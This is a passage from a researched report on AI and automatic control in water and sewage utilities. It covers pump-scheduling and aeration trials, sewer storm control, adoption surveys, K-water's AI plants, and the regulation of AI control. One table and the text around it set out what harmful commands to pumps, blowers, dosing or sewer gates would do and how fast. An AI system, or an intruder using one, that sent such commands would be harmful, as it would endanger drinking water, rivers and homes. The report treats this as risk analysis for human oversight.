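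The smallest system had the most storage for its size, enough for 116% of a day's demand. It moved the most electricity use out of the expensive hours, reducing the share used then from 57% to 48%. The largest system could store 87% of a day's demand but saved the least, because the software controlled only one of its three treatment plants. Pumping more steadily also disturbed the filters less, and the water became 12% to 28% less cloudy at three of the four systems with published turbidity figures.

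A week is a short test, and demand at two of the systems differed by 7% and 14% between the weeks. Savings of a few per cent at those two could partly reflect the weather. But costs fell at all five systems, so the software probably saved money.

A water company in Poznań, Poland, ran its Gruszczyn plant by hand until 2011, when it decided to run the plant unmanned. Energy costs were 11.5% lower in three weeks of November 2012, under new software, than in three weeks of November 2011, under conventional control. Most of the saving came from lowering the pressure at the pumps by 29%, which also reduced leaks. Better scheduling of the flow reduced the cost of extracting and treating water by only 2.7%. The 11.5% figure is approximate because the researchers measured flows and pressures but calculated the energy use, and because a large factory had increased its water consumption between the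 two periods.

In the Stembert pilot, software ran the largest pumps automatically for 16 days. Every morning it sent the electricity supplier a plan for the next day, with a figure for each quarter-hour, and then tried to keep to it. The software used machine learning to predict electricity prices and water demand. It could use two reservoirs of 30,000 cubic metres each, but had to leave at least 12,000 cubic metres in one and 15,000 in the other.

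Boukas and colleagues report that the electricity for these pumps cost 10.7% less than in a simulation of the old level rules. The saving was 6.7% for all pumping and 3.6% for the whole station. About 30% of the total saving came from pumps that the software did not control. The researchers attribute this to indirect effects, but an error in the simulation could also explain it.

American utilities have used commercial schedulers since at least 2004. Derceto's Aquadapt software chooses when to run pumps and valves, and Bunn, in a conference abstract, calls it "real-time and fully automatic". Derceto gives these figures for four customers:

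| Utility | First installed | People in the area controlled | Pumps | Saving in energy costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Bay Municipal Utility District, California | 2004 | 660,000 | 66 | 13% |
| WaterOne, Kansas | 2006 | 375,000 | 62 | 20% |
| Washington Suburban Sanitary Commission, Maryland | 2006 | 1.6 million | 81 | 11% |
| Eastern Municipal Water District, California | 2006 | 570,000 | 84 | 10% to 15% |

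These figures come from the vendor, which doesn't explain how it estimated what each utility would have paid otherwise. The trade magazine Water & Wastes Digest (2009) gives a similar saving of more than 13% for Eastern Municipal. East Bay was an unusually well-prepared customer, since it had taken part in research on energy-saving control and developed its own strategy, according to the Water Research Foundation's *Energy and Water Quality Management System (EWQMS) Saves Electricity Dollars*.

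By 2009, one company's software was scheduling 293 pumps in areas with a total of 3.2 million people. Automatic scheduling has spread first among large utilities, where the savings are greatest and control over the pumps affects the most people.

A utility can also save money without giving software control. In California's Cucamonga Valley, software advised operators on reducing demand charges, which depend on a customer's peak power draw rather than its total consumption. These charges fell by 41%, or more than $140,000, according to the California Energy Commission (2021). In a later pilot of another decision-support program, WaterWatch, each use reduced energy demand by about 4% over five days. The California Energy Commission (2024) expects weekly use to save up to 312 megawatt-hours a year at that site. K-water's energy management, which includes pump scheduling, saves $1.44 million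 a year, according to Shin.

Software that only recommends a schedule works well for pumps because an operator can review a day's schedule in a few minutes, whereas coagulant doses may need to change every few minutes during a storm. Automatic control mainly saves the operator's time and reacts sooner when demand differs from the forecast.

In the Dutch trials, the utilities installed the predictive software on top of their existing level controls, which remained as a backup. If the scheduler crashed, the pumps could go back to following the tank level. But if the scheduler kept running and sent harmful commands, the backup would help only if the PLC rejected those commands or took over when a tank reached its limit.

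## Automatic control of aeration and sewers in wastewater systems

A sewage plant has to take wastewater as it arrives, whereas a water utility can choose when to fill its tanks. The flow rises when people get up, falls at night and can multiply in a storm. If the plant can't treat all of it, operators have to store the excess or release it partly treated.

Bacteria do most of the treatment, and the process responds to control at several speeds. The oxygen in the tank changes within minutes of a command to the blowers. The ammonia leaving the tank changes over hours, as sewage moves through. The number of bacteria changes over days or weeks and depends on the sludge age, the average time that bacteria stay in the plant before a pump removes them. If the tanks hold 20,000 kilograms of sludge and the pump removes 2,000 kilograms a day, the sludge age is 10 days. In *Emissions, Energy, and Performance*,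 a full-scale test of treatment with little oxygen, the sludge age ranged from 7 to 32 days.

Nitrifiers, the bacteria that turn ammonia into nitrate, grow especially slowly. According to the International Water Association (2023), they need enough oxygen, ammonia and a long enough sludge age, and the plant needs enough of them. If an operator removes sludge faster than the nitrifiers reproduce, they disappear, and adding more air won't restore them.

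### What small towns use

Many small towns treat their sewage in lagoons, which are large shallow ponds. Suppose the town of 1,000 people described earlier produces 300 cubic metres of sewage a day and has a lagoon that covers two hectares and is 1.5 metres deep. The lagoon holds 30,000 cubic metres, or 100 days of sewage. Algae and wind supply much of the oxygen. The only controls may be a hand-operated outlet valve and perhaps a timer for a few floating aerators. A day's sewage is only 1% of the lagoon's volume, so a mistake that lasts a day has little effect.

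A mobile home park or school may instead have a package plant, a factory-built unit with a blower, a settling tank and a pump or two. *Full-scale Study Of A Continuous-flow Intermittent Aeration Anoxic/oxic Bioreactor* tested a small plant for nearly a year and varied three settings: the share of time the air was on, how much liquid the plant recirculated, and how long sewage stayed in the tank. An operator might set the blower to run for 15 minutes in every half hour and leave it on that schedule for months. Someone with remote control of the timer could turn off the air, but this would affect very few people.

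Large plants do most of the treatment. *Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80% of France's 21,474 sewage plants in 2016 had a capacity below 2,000 population equivalents, where one equivalent is the pollution one person produces. These small plants had only 9% of the country's total capacity.

### From fixed blowers to a learned model

Aeration uses between 45% and 75% of the electricity at an activated sludge plant, according to the California Energy Commission (2025). The bacteria in a plant that treats 10,000 cubic metres a day might need 80 kilograms of oxygen an hour at night, 200 at mid-morning, and 140 on average.

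The simplest way to control aeration is to run the blowers at a fixed speed. To be safe, the operator sets them for the morning peak, so over the day they supply 43% more air than the bacteria need. *Addressing Controllability Challenges in Aeration Systems* (Lee, Hatcher and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that nearly half of wastewater plants still run in manual mode and bypass even basic automatic control.

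The next method, dissolved-oxygen control, uses a probe to measure the oxygen in the tank. A PLC speeds up the blowers or opens an air valve when the level falls below a setpoint, such as 2 milligrams per litre. This matches the air to the bacteria's demand, but the oxygen level doesn't show how much ammonia remains. *Incremental machine learning and genetic algorithm* notes that many plants with such control still supply too much or too little air as the load changes through the day.

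Ammonia-based control adds a second loop. A probe measures ammonia, often near the end of the tank, and the controller uses the reading to change the oxygen setpoint. If the target is 2 milligrams of ammonia per litre and the probe reads 1, the bacteria are doing more than necessary, so the controller lowers the oxygen setpoint. The saving comes from the way nitrifiers respond to oxygen:

r = r_max × O ÷ (K + O)

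Here r is the rate at which they remove ammonia, r_max is the rate with unlimited oxygen, O is the oxygen level, and K is the oxygen level at which they work at half speed. If K is 0.5 milligrams per litre, lowering the oxygen from 2 to 1 reduces the rate from 80% of the maximum to 67%. Oxygen also dissolves faster when the water contains less of it, in proportion to the gap between the oxygen level and the most the water can hold, which is about 9 milligrams per litre at 20°C. The same reduction widens this gap from 7 to 8, so the blowers can dissolve the same amount of oxygen with 12.5% less air.

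Zhan and Ikehata cite typical savings of 15% to 25% of aeration energy from ammonia-based control. *Ammonia-Based Aeration Control On-Line Probes to Save Energy Cost and Meet Compliance* adds that limiting the air can improve denitrification, in which other bacteria turn nitrate into harmless nitrogen gas. Those bacteria work best with almost no oxygen.

An ammonia probe at the end of the tank detects a surge only after the sewage has passed through, too late to treat it with more air. A forecast lets the controller act sooner. *From Step Tests to Soft Sensors* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, combined feedback from the probe with forecasts of incoming ammonia and of how much the bacteria could treat. In a controlled comparison, the average distance from the ammonia target fell from 0.31 to 0.11 milligrams per litre.

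A learned model can choose the oxygen setpoint or the hours of aeration directly. Abitbol and colleagues studied software from the French company Purecontrol that uses weather forecasts and electricity prices to predict the incoming pollution and calculate the cheapest way to treat it. The software also needs a flowmeter, an oxygen or redox probe, and ammonium and nitrate tests about once a week. (Redox is an electrical measurement that indicates how much oxygen is available to the bacteria.) The weekly tests let it work without a continuous ammonia probe, but someone has to take the samples.

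| Method | What it adds | Main sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed blowers or a timer | A steady or scheduled supply of air | None |
| Dissolved-oxygen control | Air that follows the bacteria's demand | Oxygen probe |
| Ammonia-based control | An oxygen setpoint that follows the remaining ammonia | Oxygen and ammonia probes |
| Ammonia control with a forecast | A response before the surge arrives | The same, plus measurements of the incoming sewage |
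| Learned model | Predictions fitted to the plant, and use of cheaper electricity | Flowmeter, oxygen or redox probe, regular laboratory tests |

The first four methods can all work with settings that people choose, which puts them no higher than step 3 on the automation scale. A learned model can be on step 4, 5 or 6, depending on who applies its setpoints.

*Full-Scale Development and Piloting of a Hybrid Digital Twin*, by Johnson, Yang and colleagues, describes pilots at four US plants, all in advisory mode. At the Agua Nueva plant in Pima County, Arizona, the software recommends oxygen setpoints twice a day. At a plant in Durham, Oregon, it recommends alum doses, which operators enter into SCADA by hand because the utility kept the software off its controllers for cybersecurity reasons.

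### Trials at working plants

The French study provides the strongest evidence on AI control of aeration. Abitbol and colleagues analysed 164 plants run by the water company Veolia between January 2022 and July 2025. The plants adopted the AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in electricity use at plants that had just switched with the change over the same weeks at plants that hadn't. The baseline was ordinary automatic control with fixed thresholds.

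Full-time AI control reduced a plant's electricity use by 5.4% and its electricity bill by 8.2% over the first ten weeks. Aeration accounts for about half of the electricity, so the saving on aeration alone was probably about 11%. The treated water also became slightly cleaner, as ammonium fell by 0.29 milligrams per litre from a baseline of 1.73. During the heaviest rain, the AI plants used more electricity but returned to normal sooner. The faster return offset most of the extra electricity that such a storm normally requires over the day.

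The AI made no significant difference at the 20% of plants that had used the least electricity per cubic metre before it was installed. These plants probably already wasted little electricity.

The average saving was also smaller in practice, at 3% of electricity, because the AI was off 42% of the time after installation. Of the hours it was off, 46% were because plant managers had withdrawn permission, 24% because Purecontrol's staff had taken over, and 30% because the connection had failed. When the AI stopped, the plants went back to fixed thresholds. The AI had real authority over the blowers, but it had little leverage because managers could withdraw that authority and often did.

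Small plants had less reason to install automatic control. At plants with an average capacity of 20,000 population equivalents, it saved an average of about €10,400 a year and cost about €2,800. If the saving shrinks in proportion to capacity, a plant with a capacity of 2,000 would save about €1,000 a year, which is less than the cost. Veolia generally excluded plants below 10,000 for this reason.

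Purecontrol's computers serve about 500 plants, roughly half of them run by Veolia. The plants belong to many local authorities, but an intruder in those computers might be able to send setpoints to hundreds of plants.

Two other trials have weaker baselines, so it is harder to tell how much the software saved. *Optimization of denitrification carbon source, nitrification aeration and coagulants dosing* (Show, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a City University of Hong Kong study, tested an AI that adjusted a full-scale municipal plant by itself. Compared with manual operation, the AI used 8% less electricity for aeration, 11% less sodium acetate (a carbon source for denitrifying bacteria), 34% less of one coagulant and 66% less of another. The researchers put the total saving at $206,500 a year.

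The coagulant figures suggest that the operators had been adding far more than the plant needed. Ordinary automatic control might have achieved some of the savings. The French plants, by contrast, already had such control before they installed the AI.

Guri, a city near Seoul, tested an automatic system at its Galmae sewage plant. The Asia Business Daily's *Stable Water Quality Management and Energy Savings* reports that the plant used 14% less chemical and 28% less air from its blowers than before installation. The city didn't announce how long the trial lasted or whether the incoming sewage had changed. Temperature alone could affect the results, because bacteria work faster in warm water. The project cost 3.7 billion won (about $2.6 million) and included new measuring and control equipment, so the software may not account for all of the savings.

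It is also hard to measure the effect of advice that operators often ignore. At a plant in Woonsocket, Rhode Island, the dose of ferric chloride, which removes phosphorus, fell by 15% after a model began recommending doses. But operators at first followed only about 40% of the recommendations, according to Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*. The operators may have learned from the model or cut the dose for other reasons.

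### When the probe is wrong

The Blue Plains plant in Washington, DC, which treats about 1.1 million cubic metres of wastewater a day, shows that automatic control can appear to work when it doesn't. Six of its 12 nitrification tanks use ammonia-based control, which Lee and colleagues evaluated over 267 days. The other six use dissolved-oxygen control, which they evaluated over 153 days.

The ammonia probes' readings put ammonia-based control within 10% of its setpoint 74% of the time, but the figure fell to 29% after the researchers corrected the readings with laboratory measurements. The operator's screen can show perfect control while the true value is off target, as with the faulty chlorine sensor described earlier. The probes also needed frequent attention, including 14 calibration adjustments or electrode replacements during the study.

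The oxygen probes were more accurate, but the air valves often couldn't supply the airflow the controller called for. In two zones the valves were open beyond their useful range 78% and 63% of the time, so opening them further added little air. Dissolved oxygen was within 10% of its setpoint only 24% of the time. Lee and colleagues estimate that fixing the physical limits, which better software could not do, could raise this to 72%.

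In the tanks with dissolved-oxygen control, ammonia stayed below 0.5 milligrams per litre, well under the target of 2.0 in the other tanks, so the results above don't mean the plant was polluting the river.

A model can help find a miscalibrated probe. At Agua Nueva, the software used the amount of air the bacteria consumed to calculate how much ammonia must have entered the plant. The plant's ammonia probe consistently read higher than the calculated value. Johnson and colleagues found that staff had calibrated the probe with a test kit that gave high readings because of sulphides in the sewage.

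But the same software made a serious mistake when staff took a neighbouring tank out of service. The two tanks shared a sludge pump, and the model attributed half of the sludge removed to each. With one tank shut, all of the sludge came from the other, but the model still counted only half of it and so overestimated how much was left. A controller acting on that estimate might have removed bacteria the plant needed.

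### Storing storms in the sewers

Many older cities have combined sewers, which carry rain and sewage in the same pipes. In heavy rain, the pipes can receive more than the treatment plant can take, and the excess spills untreated into a river. But the rain may fill one pipe while another still has room. Real-time control uses level sensors and motorised gates to hold water back where there is space and release it later. A sewer 2 metres in diameter and 1 kilometre long can hold about 3,100 cubic metres. If it is a third full, it has room for up to 2,100 more, although a slope or safety margin would reduce this.

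Sewers in South Bend, Indiana, spilled more than 7.6 million cubic metres (2 billion gallons) a year before 2012, according to EPA (2021). The city agreed to sewer improvements worth an estimated $509.5 million (EPA's *City of South Bend*, 2011). It also worked with researchers at the University of Notre Dame, who developed a control system and helped found a company, EmNet, to sell it (University of Notre Dame's *Smart sewer technology leads to nearly $450 million in savings*).

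The system has more than 165 sensors and software agents and controls 13 gates and valves, according to a company announcement on 3BL Media. EPA's *Combined Sewer Overflow Smart Sewers* compares it to a commodities market in which parts of the network trade capacity. In such a market, a pipe about to overflow would bid more for space in the main sewer than a half-empty one, so the gates would let the first pipe drain and hold back the second. Operators can override the system at any time.

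EPA reports that overflows have fallen by more than 70%, or about 3.8 million cubic metres (1 billion gallons) a year. That implies they started at no more than 5.4 million cubic metres, but EPA gives 7.6 million for the years before 2012. The agency may have used different years, and overflows vary with the rain. The city was also under orders to improve its sewers, so other work may have contributed. Still, the weather alone is unlikely to explain such a large reduction.

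The sensors also changed what South Bend had to build. Its revised plan will cost about $276 million, compared with at least $700 million to finish the original. The revised plan still includes a larger treatment plant and three facilities to store and treat overflow, and the city has until 2038 to complete it.

Other cities give their software different amounts of authority. In Fort Wayne, Indiana, operators watch live data and raise or lower a weir in a largely manual process. In Evansville, Indiana, an AI system predicts the treatment plant's spare capacity up to an hour ahead and recommends pumping rates. In Ormond Beach, Florida, a cloud platform sends commands over the mobile phone network to pumps that drain a chain of lakes. Before Hurricane Irma in 2017, the city used the platform to release about 86,000 cubic metres of water and make room for the rain.

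### What bad control can do

The effects of a harmful command depend on which equipment receives it and, for sewers, on the weather. The times below are typical but vary from place to place.

| Command | Result | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a town's well pump | Taps run dry | When the tower empties, perhaps in a day |
| Overdose a drinking water chemical | Customers may drink unsafe water | Hours |
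| Stop a sewage plant's blowers | Ammonia and organic waste reach the river | Hours |
| Remove too much sludge | Treatment weakens as bacteria disappear | Days |
| Stop a lift station | Sewage backs up and spills | Less than an hour to several hours |
| Close a sewer gate in a storm | Streets and basements flood | Minutes to hours |

People can go without a sewage plant more easily than without tap water. If the blowers stop, toilets still flush and sewage still runs downhill, so an AI in control of the plant could pollute a river but couldn't easily withhold the service. Lift stations, which attackers hit in July 2026, are the main exception. If a station receives 30 cubic metres an hour and its pit and pipes can hold another 20 cubic metres, sewage will start to spill 40 minutes after the pumps stop. The utility can't turn off the inflow, but it can bring in portable pumps or tanker lorries.

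An intruder who took control of sewer gates could do very little harm in dry weather, because the pipes have plenty of spare capacity. In a storm, wrongly closed gates could flood homes, and crews might struggle to reach the gates.

Damage to the bacteria can last much longer than the command that caused it. If someone tripled the sludge removal in the example at the start of this section, the sludge age would fall from 10 days to 3.3, too short for nitrifiers to survive in cold water. Suppose the plant lost 90% of them before staff noticed. The population would take ten days to recover if the survivors doubled every three days, and almost three weeks if they doubled every six. Staff could speed this up by bringing in sludge from another town's plant, if that plant was still healthy. They would also have several days to notice the problem, because routine laboratory tests would show the sludge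 thinning out.

Pollution from a sewage plant can also affect drinking water if another town takes its supply from the same river. Ammonia uses up chlorine, so if a failed sewage plant raised the ammonia in the river by 0.5 milligrams per litre, a water plant downstream could need about 4 milligrams per litre more chlorine to keep the same protection. A water plant that normally added 2 milligrams per litre would have to triple its dose, and its chlorine feeder might not be able to deliver that much.

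## Where AI has been given control and why most utilities have not adopted it

Few water utilities let AI run their equipment. In a survey of large American utilities around 2022, a quarter had tried AI, but none had fully and permanently adopted it. South Korea's K-water, however, had installed AI at 43 treatment plants by 2024. It could spread the cost of its software over plants that supply many cities, while a typical American system has one small plant and would save little money by using AI.

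### What American utilities report

The best survey is still *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, by Rapp, Capener and Sowby. They found 493 active community systems in the federal database that served at least 100,000 people, and looked for the email address of each utility's operations manager. They invited 366 utilities to take part and received 49 valid replies, a response rate of 13%. The paper appeared in 2023, but they submitted it in May 2022, so the answers predate ChatGPT.

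Twelve of the 49 utilities (24%) had used AI. They had experimented with predictions, run models by hand to analyse data, or connected AI to part of their system. None reported a full-scale application in continuous use. Four said they had used AI in treatment, and most of the others had used it in their pipe networks.

With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 36%, even if the utilities that replied were typical. They may not have been, since some of the people invited wrote back that they didn't know how to answer, and others who knew little about AI probably ignored the email. If none of the other 317 utilities had used AI, the share among all those invited would be 3%.

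The survey could also have missed some automation. Rapp and colleagues note that some respondents may have used AI without knowing it because it was built into other products. Respondents may also not have counted pump schedulers such as Derceto's Aquadapt as AI, since these can work from equations without learning from data. The absence of fully integrated AI therefore doesn't mean that people made every decision.

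The survey left out systems that serve fewer than 100,000 people, which make up 99% of community systems. Rapp and colleagues expect much lower uptake among them because smaller systems are less complex.

Of the 37 utilities that hadn't used AI or weren't sure whether they had, 25 planned to use it within five years or thought they might. No later survey includes the same question, so it is hard to tell how many did.

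The largest recent survey, which covered attitudes and policies, received voluntary, anonymous replies from 2,171 people who work in drinking water and wastewater systems across North America (AWWA, 2026). AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) dates the survey to late 2025 and reports that 49% said they had no policy on the use of AI and 56% expected generative AI to have some positive effect. These are percentages of respondents rather than utilities, so a large utility could be counted many times.

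WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a smaller survey with about 100 respondents, reports that 2% of utilities use AI at scale. That figure is probably based on two answers. The survey covered asset management, which includes deciding which pipes and pumps to repair or replace, but not pump control.

None of these surveys counts the plants where AI controls equipment. Many utilities that "use AI" may only have staff who draft letters with a chatbot. CISA and its partners make a similar distinction in their guidance, placing large language models mostly on office networks, and other machine-learning models closer to the equipment. A chatbot on an office computer can't open a valve unless someone connects it to the control system.

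But an operator can ask a chatbot how much coagulant to add and then enter the answer into SCADA. That would amount to advisory mode, even if the utility never decided to adopt it. A policy on AI use could prevent this, but about half of AWWA's respondents didn't have one.

### Eight processes at 43 plants

K-water began with a $0.42 million dosing project at Hwaseong. According to Shin, it then spent $2.73 million on a pilot of the whole system and $31.9 million on extending it, a total of about $34.6 million. The South Korean government paid 30%.

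The AI controls eight treatment processes, most of which were only semi-automatic in 2020:

| Process | What the AI sets |
|---|---|
| Intake | How far the inlet valves open |
| Coagulation | The coagulant dose |
| Mixing | The speed of the stirring equipment |
| Disinfection | The chlorine dose |
| Settling | When the sludge collectors run |
| Filtration and activated-carbon filtration (two processes) | Which filters run, and when |
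| Ozone treatment | The ozone dose |

As with coagulant dosing, operators can step in but don't have to approve each setting. The lecture slides *AI and Digital Twin Water Treatment Plant* describe AI operation at Hwaseong as selective, which suggests that operators can run one process themselves and leave the others to the AI. The slides don't mention anyone else who can override the AI.

Visitors have confirmed part of this description. Members of a network of Asian water utilities toured Hwaseong in October 2024, and the network's report describes the system as fully in operation (A1-HRD, 2025). AWWA sent leaders to the plant a year later and reported that AI controlled the inlet valves, chemical dosing, filtration and energy use (AWWA, 2025). Both groups were K-water's guests, and neither reported testing what happens when an operator and the AI disagree.

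Other parts of the system only give warnings, and people decide what to do. Vibration sensors on the pumps check for signs of worn bearings or misaligned shafts, and cameras check for fires, leaks, intruders and workers who have fallen.

K-water plans to give the software more authority. *K-water AI-first Strategy* (Park, 2025) describes a plan to gradually expand unmanned operation and complete an autonomous water management system by 2030. Hwaseong would then move from step 5 of the automation scale to step 6. In October 2025 K-water also announced a collaboration with OpenAI that includes work on frameworks for autonomous plants, according to *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (Bluefield Research, 2025).

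South Korea's city utilities are further behind. Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026) announces what the city calls the country's first AI purification plant for a local waterworks. Busan will build the system while it reconstructs its Myeongjang plant and finish in 2029. It expects to cut operating costs by about 5%. Daejeon's Wolpyeong plant already has automatic coagulant dosing, so Busan's claim to be first must refer to AI that runs the whole plant.

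### How long K-water's investment takes to pay back

Shin divides the yearly savings into four parts:

| Source of the saving | Amount per year | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and disinfection | $1.94 million | Controls treatment |
| Electricity | $1.44 million | Schedules pumps and limits peak power use |
| Inspections | $3.15 million | Warns of equipment faults |
| Accident prevention | $0.25 million | Watches camera footage |
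| **Total** | **$6.78 million** | |

The presentation gives the total as $6.79 million, $6.76 million and $6.65 million in different places, but the differences are too small to matter. Dividing the $34.6 million cost by $6.8 million gives a payback period of about five years. K-water paid only 70% of the cost, or $24.2 million, which it would recover in about three and a half years.

Shin doesn't say whether the savings account for upkeep, which includes calibrating sensors and retraining models when a river or a plant changes. If they don't, the real payback time could be much longer. It would rise to almost seven years if annual upkeep costs 5% of the original investment, and to more than ten years if it costs 10%.

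Half of the total comes from inspections and accident prevention, where the AI only gives warnings. A utility could therefore get much of the benefit without letting AI control any equipment.

It isn't clear that anyone has measured these savings. Shin, who works for K-water, presents them as a result of the programme. But Blue Dot Network, whose scheme certified Hwaseong in November 2025, writes that extending the model to 43 plants is "projected" to save 9.5 billion won a year. That is $6.8 million at Shin's exchange rate, so Shin's figure is probably the same forecast.

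Hwaseong's own figures suggest a slower return. According to the lecture slides, the plant saves about 10 million won a year on chemicals and 100 million on electricity, or about $79,000 in total. At that rate, the pilot's cost of 3.8 billion won would take 35 years to recover. This overstates the payback time because it leaves out savings from cheaper inspections and includes development work that K-water didn't have to repeat. The systems at the other plants cost about $0.75 million each, which savings like Hwaseong's would recover in nine or ten years.

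### The same saving in a town of 1,000

A small town uses so few chemicals that even a large percentage saving is worth little. The example below uses these assumptions:

- The town of 1,000 people described earlier uses 300 cubic metres of water a day.
- It adds 1.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, which takes 3.6 litres of bleach a day. Bleach costs $1 a litre.
- If the town draws its water from a river, it also adds 30 milligrams of coagulant per litre, or 9 kilograms a day. Coagulant costs $1 a kilogram, more than a city would pay, because the town buys small quantities.
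- AI reduces chemical use by 4%, as in K-water's first dosing project, or by 14%, the figure for the whole Hwaseong plant.

| Water source | Chemical bill per year | Saving at 4% | Saving at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well, chlorine only | $1,310 | $53 | $184 |
| River, chlorine and coagulant | $4,600 | $184 | $644 |

To match K-water's five-year payback at the 4% saving, the system could cost at most about $260 at the well or $920 at the river plant, including upkeep. A single online turbidity meter might cost $3,000.

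At the river plant, the 4% saving is worth about 18 cents per person per year. If the model, sensors and maintenance cost $10,000 a year, a utility would need to serve about 54,000 people to break even at a 4% saving, or 16,000 at 14%. The real thresholds are probably higher, because larger utilities pay less for chemicals. Veolia reached a similar conclusion about sewage plants and generally excluded those with a capacity below 10,000 from its aeration software.

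Saving labour could be worth more than saving chemicals. If software saved the town's operator 15 minutes a day at $25 an hour, the median wage in the Kentucky survey, the utility would save about $2,300 a year. But at a well, the operator spends most of the daily visit reading meters, testing the water and topping up the bleach, and a model that chooses the chlorine dose would do none of these tasks.

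### What holds back larger utilities

A utility that serves half a million people spends enough on chemicals and electricity for small percentage savings to matter. The large utilities in the Rapp survey most often named staff and money as barriers. They said qualified people were hard to find and existing staff were too busy. One respondent thought software and programmers cost more than trained water professionals.

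The benefits are also hard to predict, since each installation is different and few utilities have published full accounts. Of the 12 utilities that had tried AI, only two reported saving money and one reported saving time or labour. One utility in the survey saw no need for AI because it knew of no useful process that SCADA didn't already automate. That is reasonable for a well-run plant, since the plants in the French aeration study that already used the least electricity made no significant savings by adding AI.

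Data was another common barrier, and K-water's experience shows how much preparation a utility may need. In 2020, Jeong listed a lack of quality data and a reluctance to invest in innovative technology among K-water's weaknesses, even though the company already had good computer networks and many operating records. According to K-water's *Devising HRD for Digital Transformation In Waterworks* (2024), building an AI plant includes expanding remote control, improving the network, adding measuring equipment and managing data better.

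Much of the work of preparing for AI would be useful without it. But expanding remote control also gives an intruder more equipment to command, and a utility could remain exposed even if it later abandons the AI project.

Liability gives operators a good reason for caution, since they take on much of the risk of AI control and get little of the saving. CISA and its partners write that humans are ultimately responsible for safety, and they advise utilities to agree on each party's responsibilities before an incident. They also warn that it can be difficult to trace why a model made a decision. Suppose a model adds too little coagulant during a storm and residents have to boil their water. The vendor might blame a faulty sensor and the utility might blame the model, but the state would still expect answers from the certified operator in charge.

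Several of Rapp's respondents wanted people to keep making the critical decisions. One wrote that a water system should never be "set on automatic", and another feared that staff would lose the skills they needed in an emergency. The worry about skills is well founded, but ruling out automatic operation goes too far. People also make dosing mistakes, and every Dutch water supply system was already running unmanned by 2011.

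No survey has measured how much each barrier matters, because respondents only said which ones they faced. The lack of savings is probably enough to explain low adoption at small utilities, while the shortage of expertise seems more important at large ones. WaterWorld also found skills gaps among the top barriers in 2026, along with security concerns and a lack of support from leaders. Rapp's respondents had mentioned security less often, but the two surveys asked about different uses of AI, so the difference may not reflect a change of opinion.

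### Could staff shortages and cheaper software change this?

Utilities that can't find operators may adopt AI even if it barely reduces their chemical use. Busan's mayor gave the retirement of experienced operators as one reason for the city's project. By 2018, the number of local government sewerage staff in Japan had fallen to 60% of its 1997 peak, according to NILIM, a government research institute for infrastructure.

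Cloud services could also spare each utility from hiring programmers. If a contractor runs 50 small river plants and pays $10,000 a year for software that serves all of them, each plant's share is $200, close to the $184 it would save at 4%. The contractor would still need sensors and a controllable feeder at every plant, but the software would no longer be the main obstacle. AI is therefore most likely to reach small systems through companies or agencies that run many of them.

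A shortage of staff doesn't necessarily lead to AI control, though. NILIM describes a system that learns from the records of skilled sewage plant operators, then recommends actions to less experienced staff and explains the reasons. This advisory mode makes each person more capable, but someone still has to be there to act on the advice.

Ordinary remote monitoring can save more time than AI at a simple well. If it let a contractor skip three of seven visits a week, at an hour each including the drive, it would save 156 hours a year, worth $3,900 at $25 an hour. The monitoring would need only a cellular modem and a few sensors. Small systems are therefore likely to get remote connections long before they get AI.

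State rules on unattended plants limit how much labour either technology can save. A small river plant in South Carolina must have an operator present whenever it is producing water, so it would need the same number of staff on site even with an excellent dosing model. If states relaxed such rules, AI control would become much more attractive to the small plants that require the most operating decisions.

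The Hwaseong plant still had 25 employees in 2024. Blue Dot Network credits the plant with a 78% improvement in "labour efficiency", but this doesn't show that K-water needs fewer people to run it.

### Rules on giving AI control

American federal agencies have given utilities advice on AI control but no binding rules. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners recommends limiting active AI control without a human in the loop, but it is voluntary. State rules on unattended plants have more force, although they apply to any automatic control, not only AI.

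Under the guidance, utilities should first consider whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should test it away from the working plant, set limits beyond which control returns to a non-AI system, and record the AI's actions under its own identity so that investigators can tell them apart from an operator's. The guidance also recommends negotiating contracts that let utilities disable AI features. Such contracts are becoming more important because some control equipment now comes with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work.

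CISA and its partners also prefer systems that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way back in. This suits advisory mode, because an operator can read a recommendation on a separate screen and enter it by hand. A cloud service that adjusts a chemical feeder every five minutes is harder to reconcile with this preference, because its commands need a route into the plant.

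A utility also needs to know what happens to commands the AI has already sent. *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, Gleb Tsipursky's November 2026 column in Water Online, raises this issue in discussing Charlotte Water, a North Carolina utility whose employees helped write rules for AI. For example, a scheduler might send a PLC a full day's pumping plan at midnight. If an operator switches the scheduler off at 8 am, the PLC could follow the old plan for another 16 hours unless the stop command also cancels it.

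International standards are still in preparation. ISO's *Guideline for smart drinking water service management integrating AI technology* (2026) was a draft in July 2026. K-water, which is leading this work, hopes to sell its technology abroad, so it has a commercial interest in what the standard recommends.

The European Union has gone further and passed a binding law, the AI Act. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page explains that the act treats AI as high-risk if its makers intend it to be a safety component in water supply. Makers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them.

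These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, moved the starting date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The definition of "safety component" will determine which water systems the Act covers. The amended text, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and those whose failure would endanger people or property. A model that sets the chlorine dose seems to qualify on both grounds. A pump scheduler is a harder case because it is meant to save electricity, but its failure could empty a tank that firefighters need. A chatbot that answers questions about water bills clearly doesn't qualify.

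The Commission's draft guidelines may narrow the high-risk category. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the draft as a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once to count as high-risk. If the final version keeps that approach, a vendor could argue that its pump scheduler falls outside the rules because it is a tool for saving money, even if it controls a whole city's pumps.

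## How storage, equipment limits and manual operation contain failures and attacks

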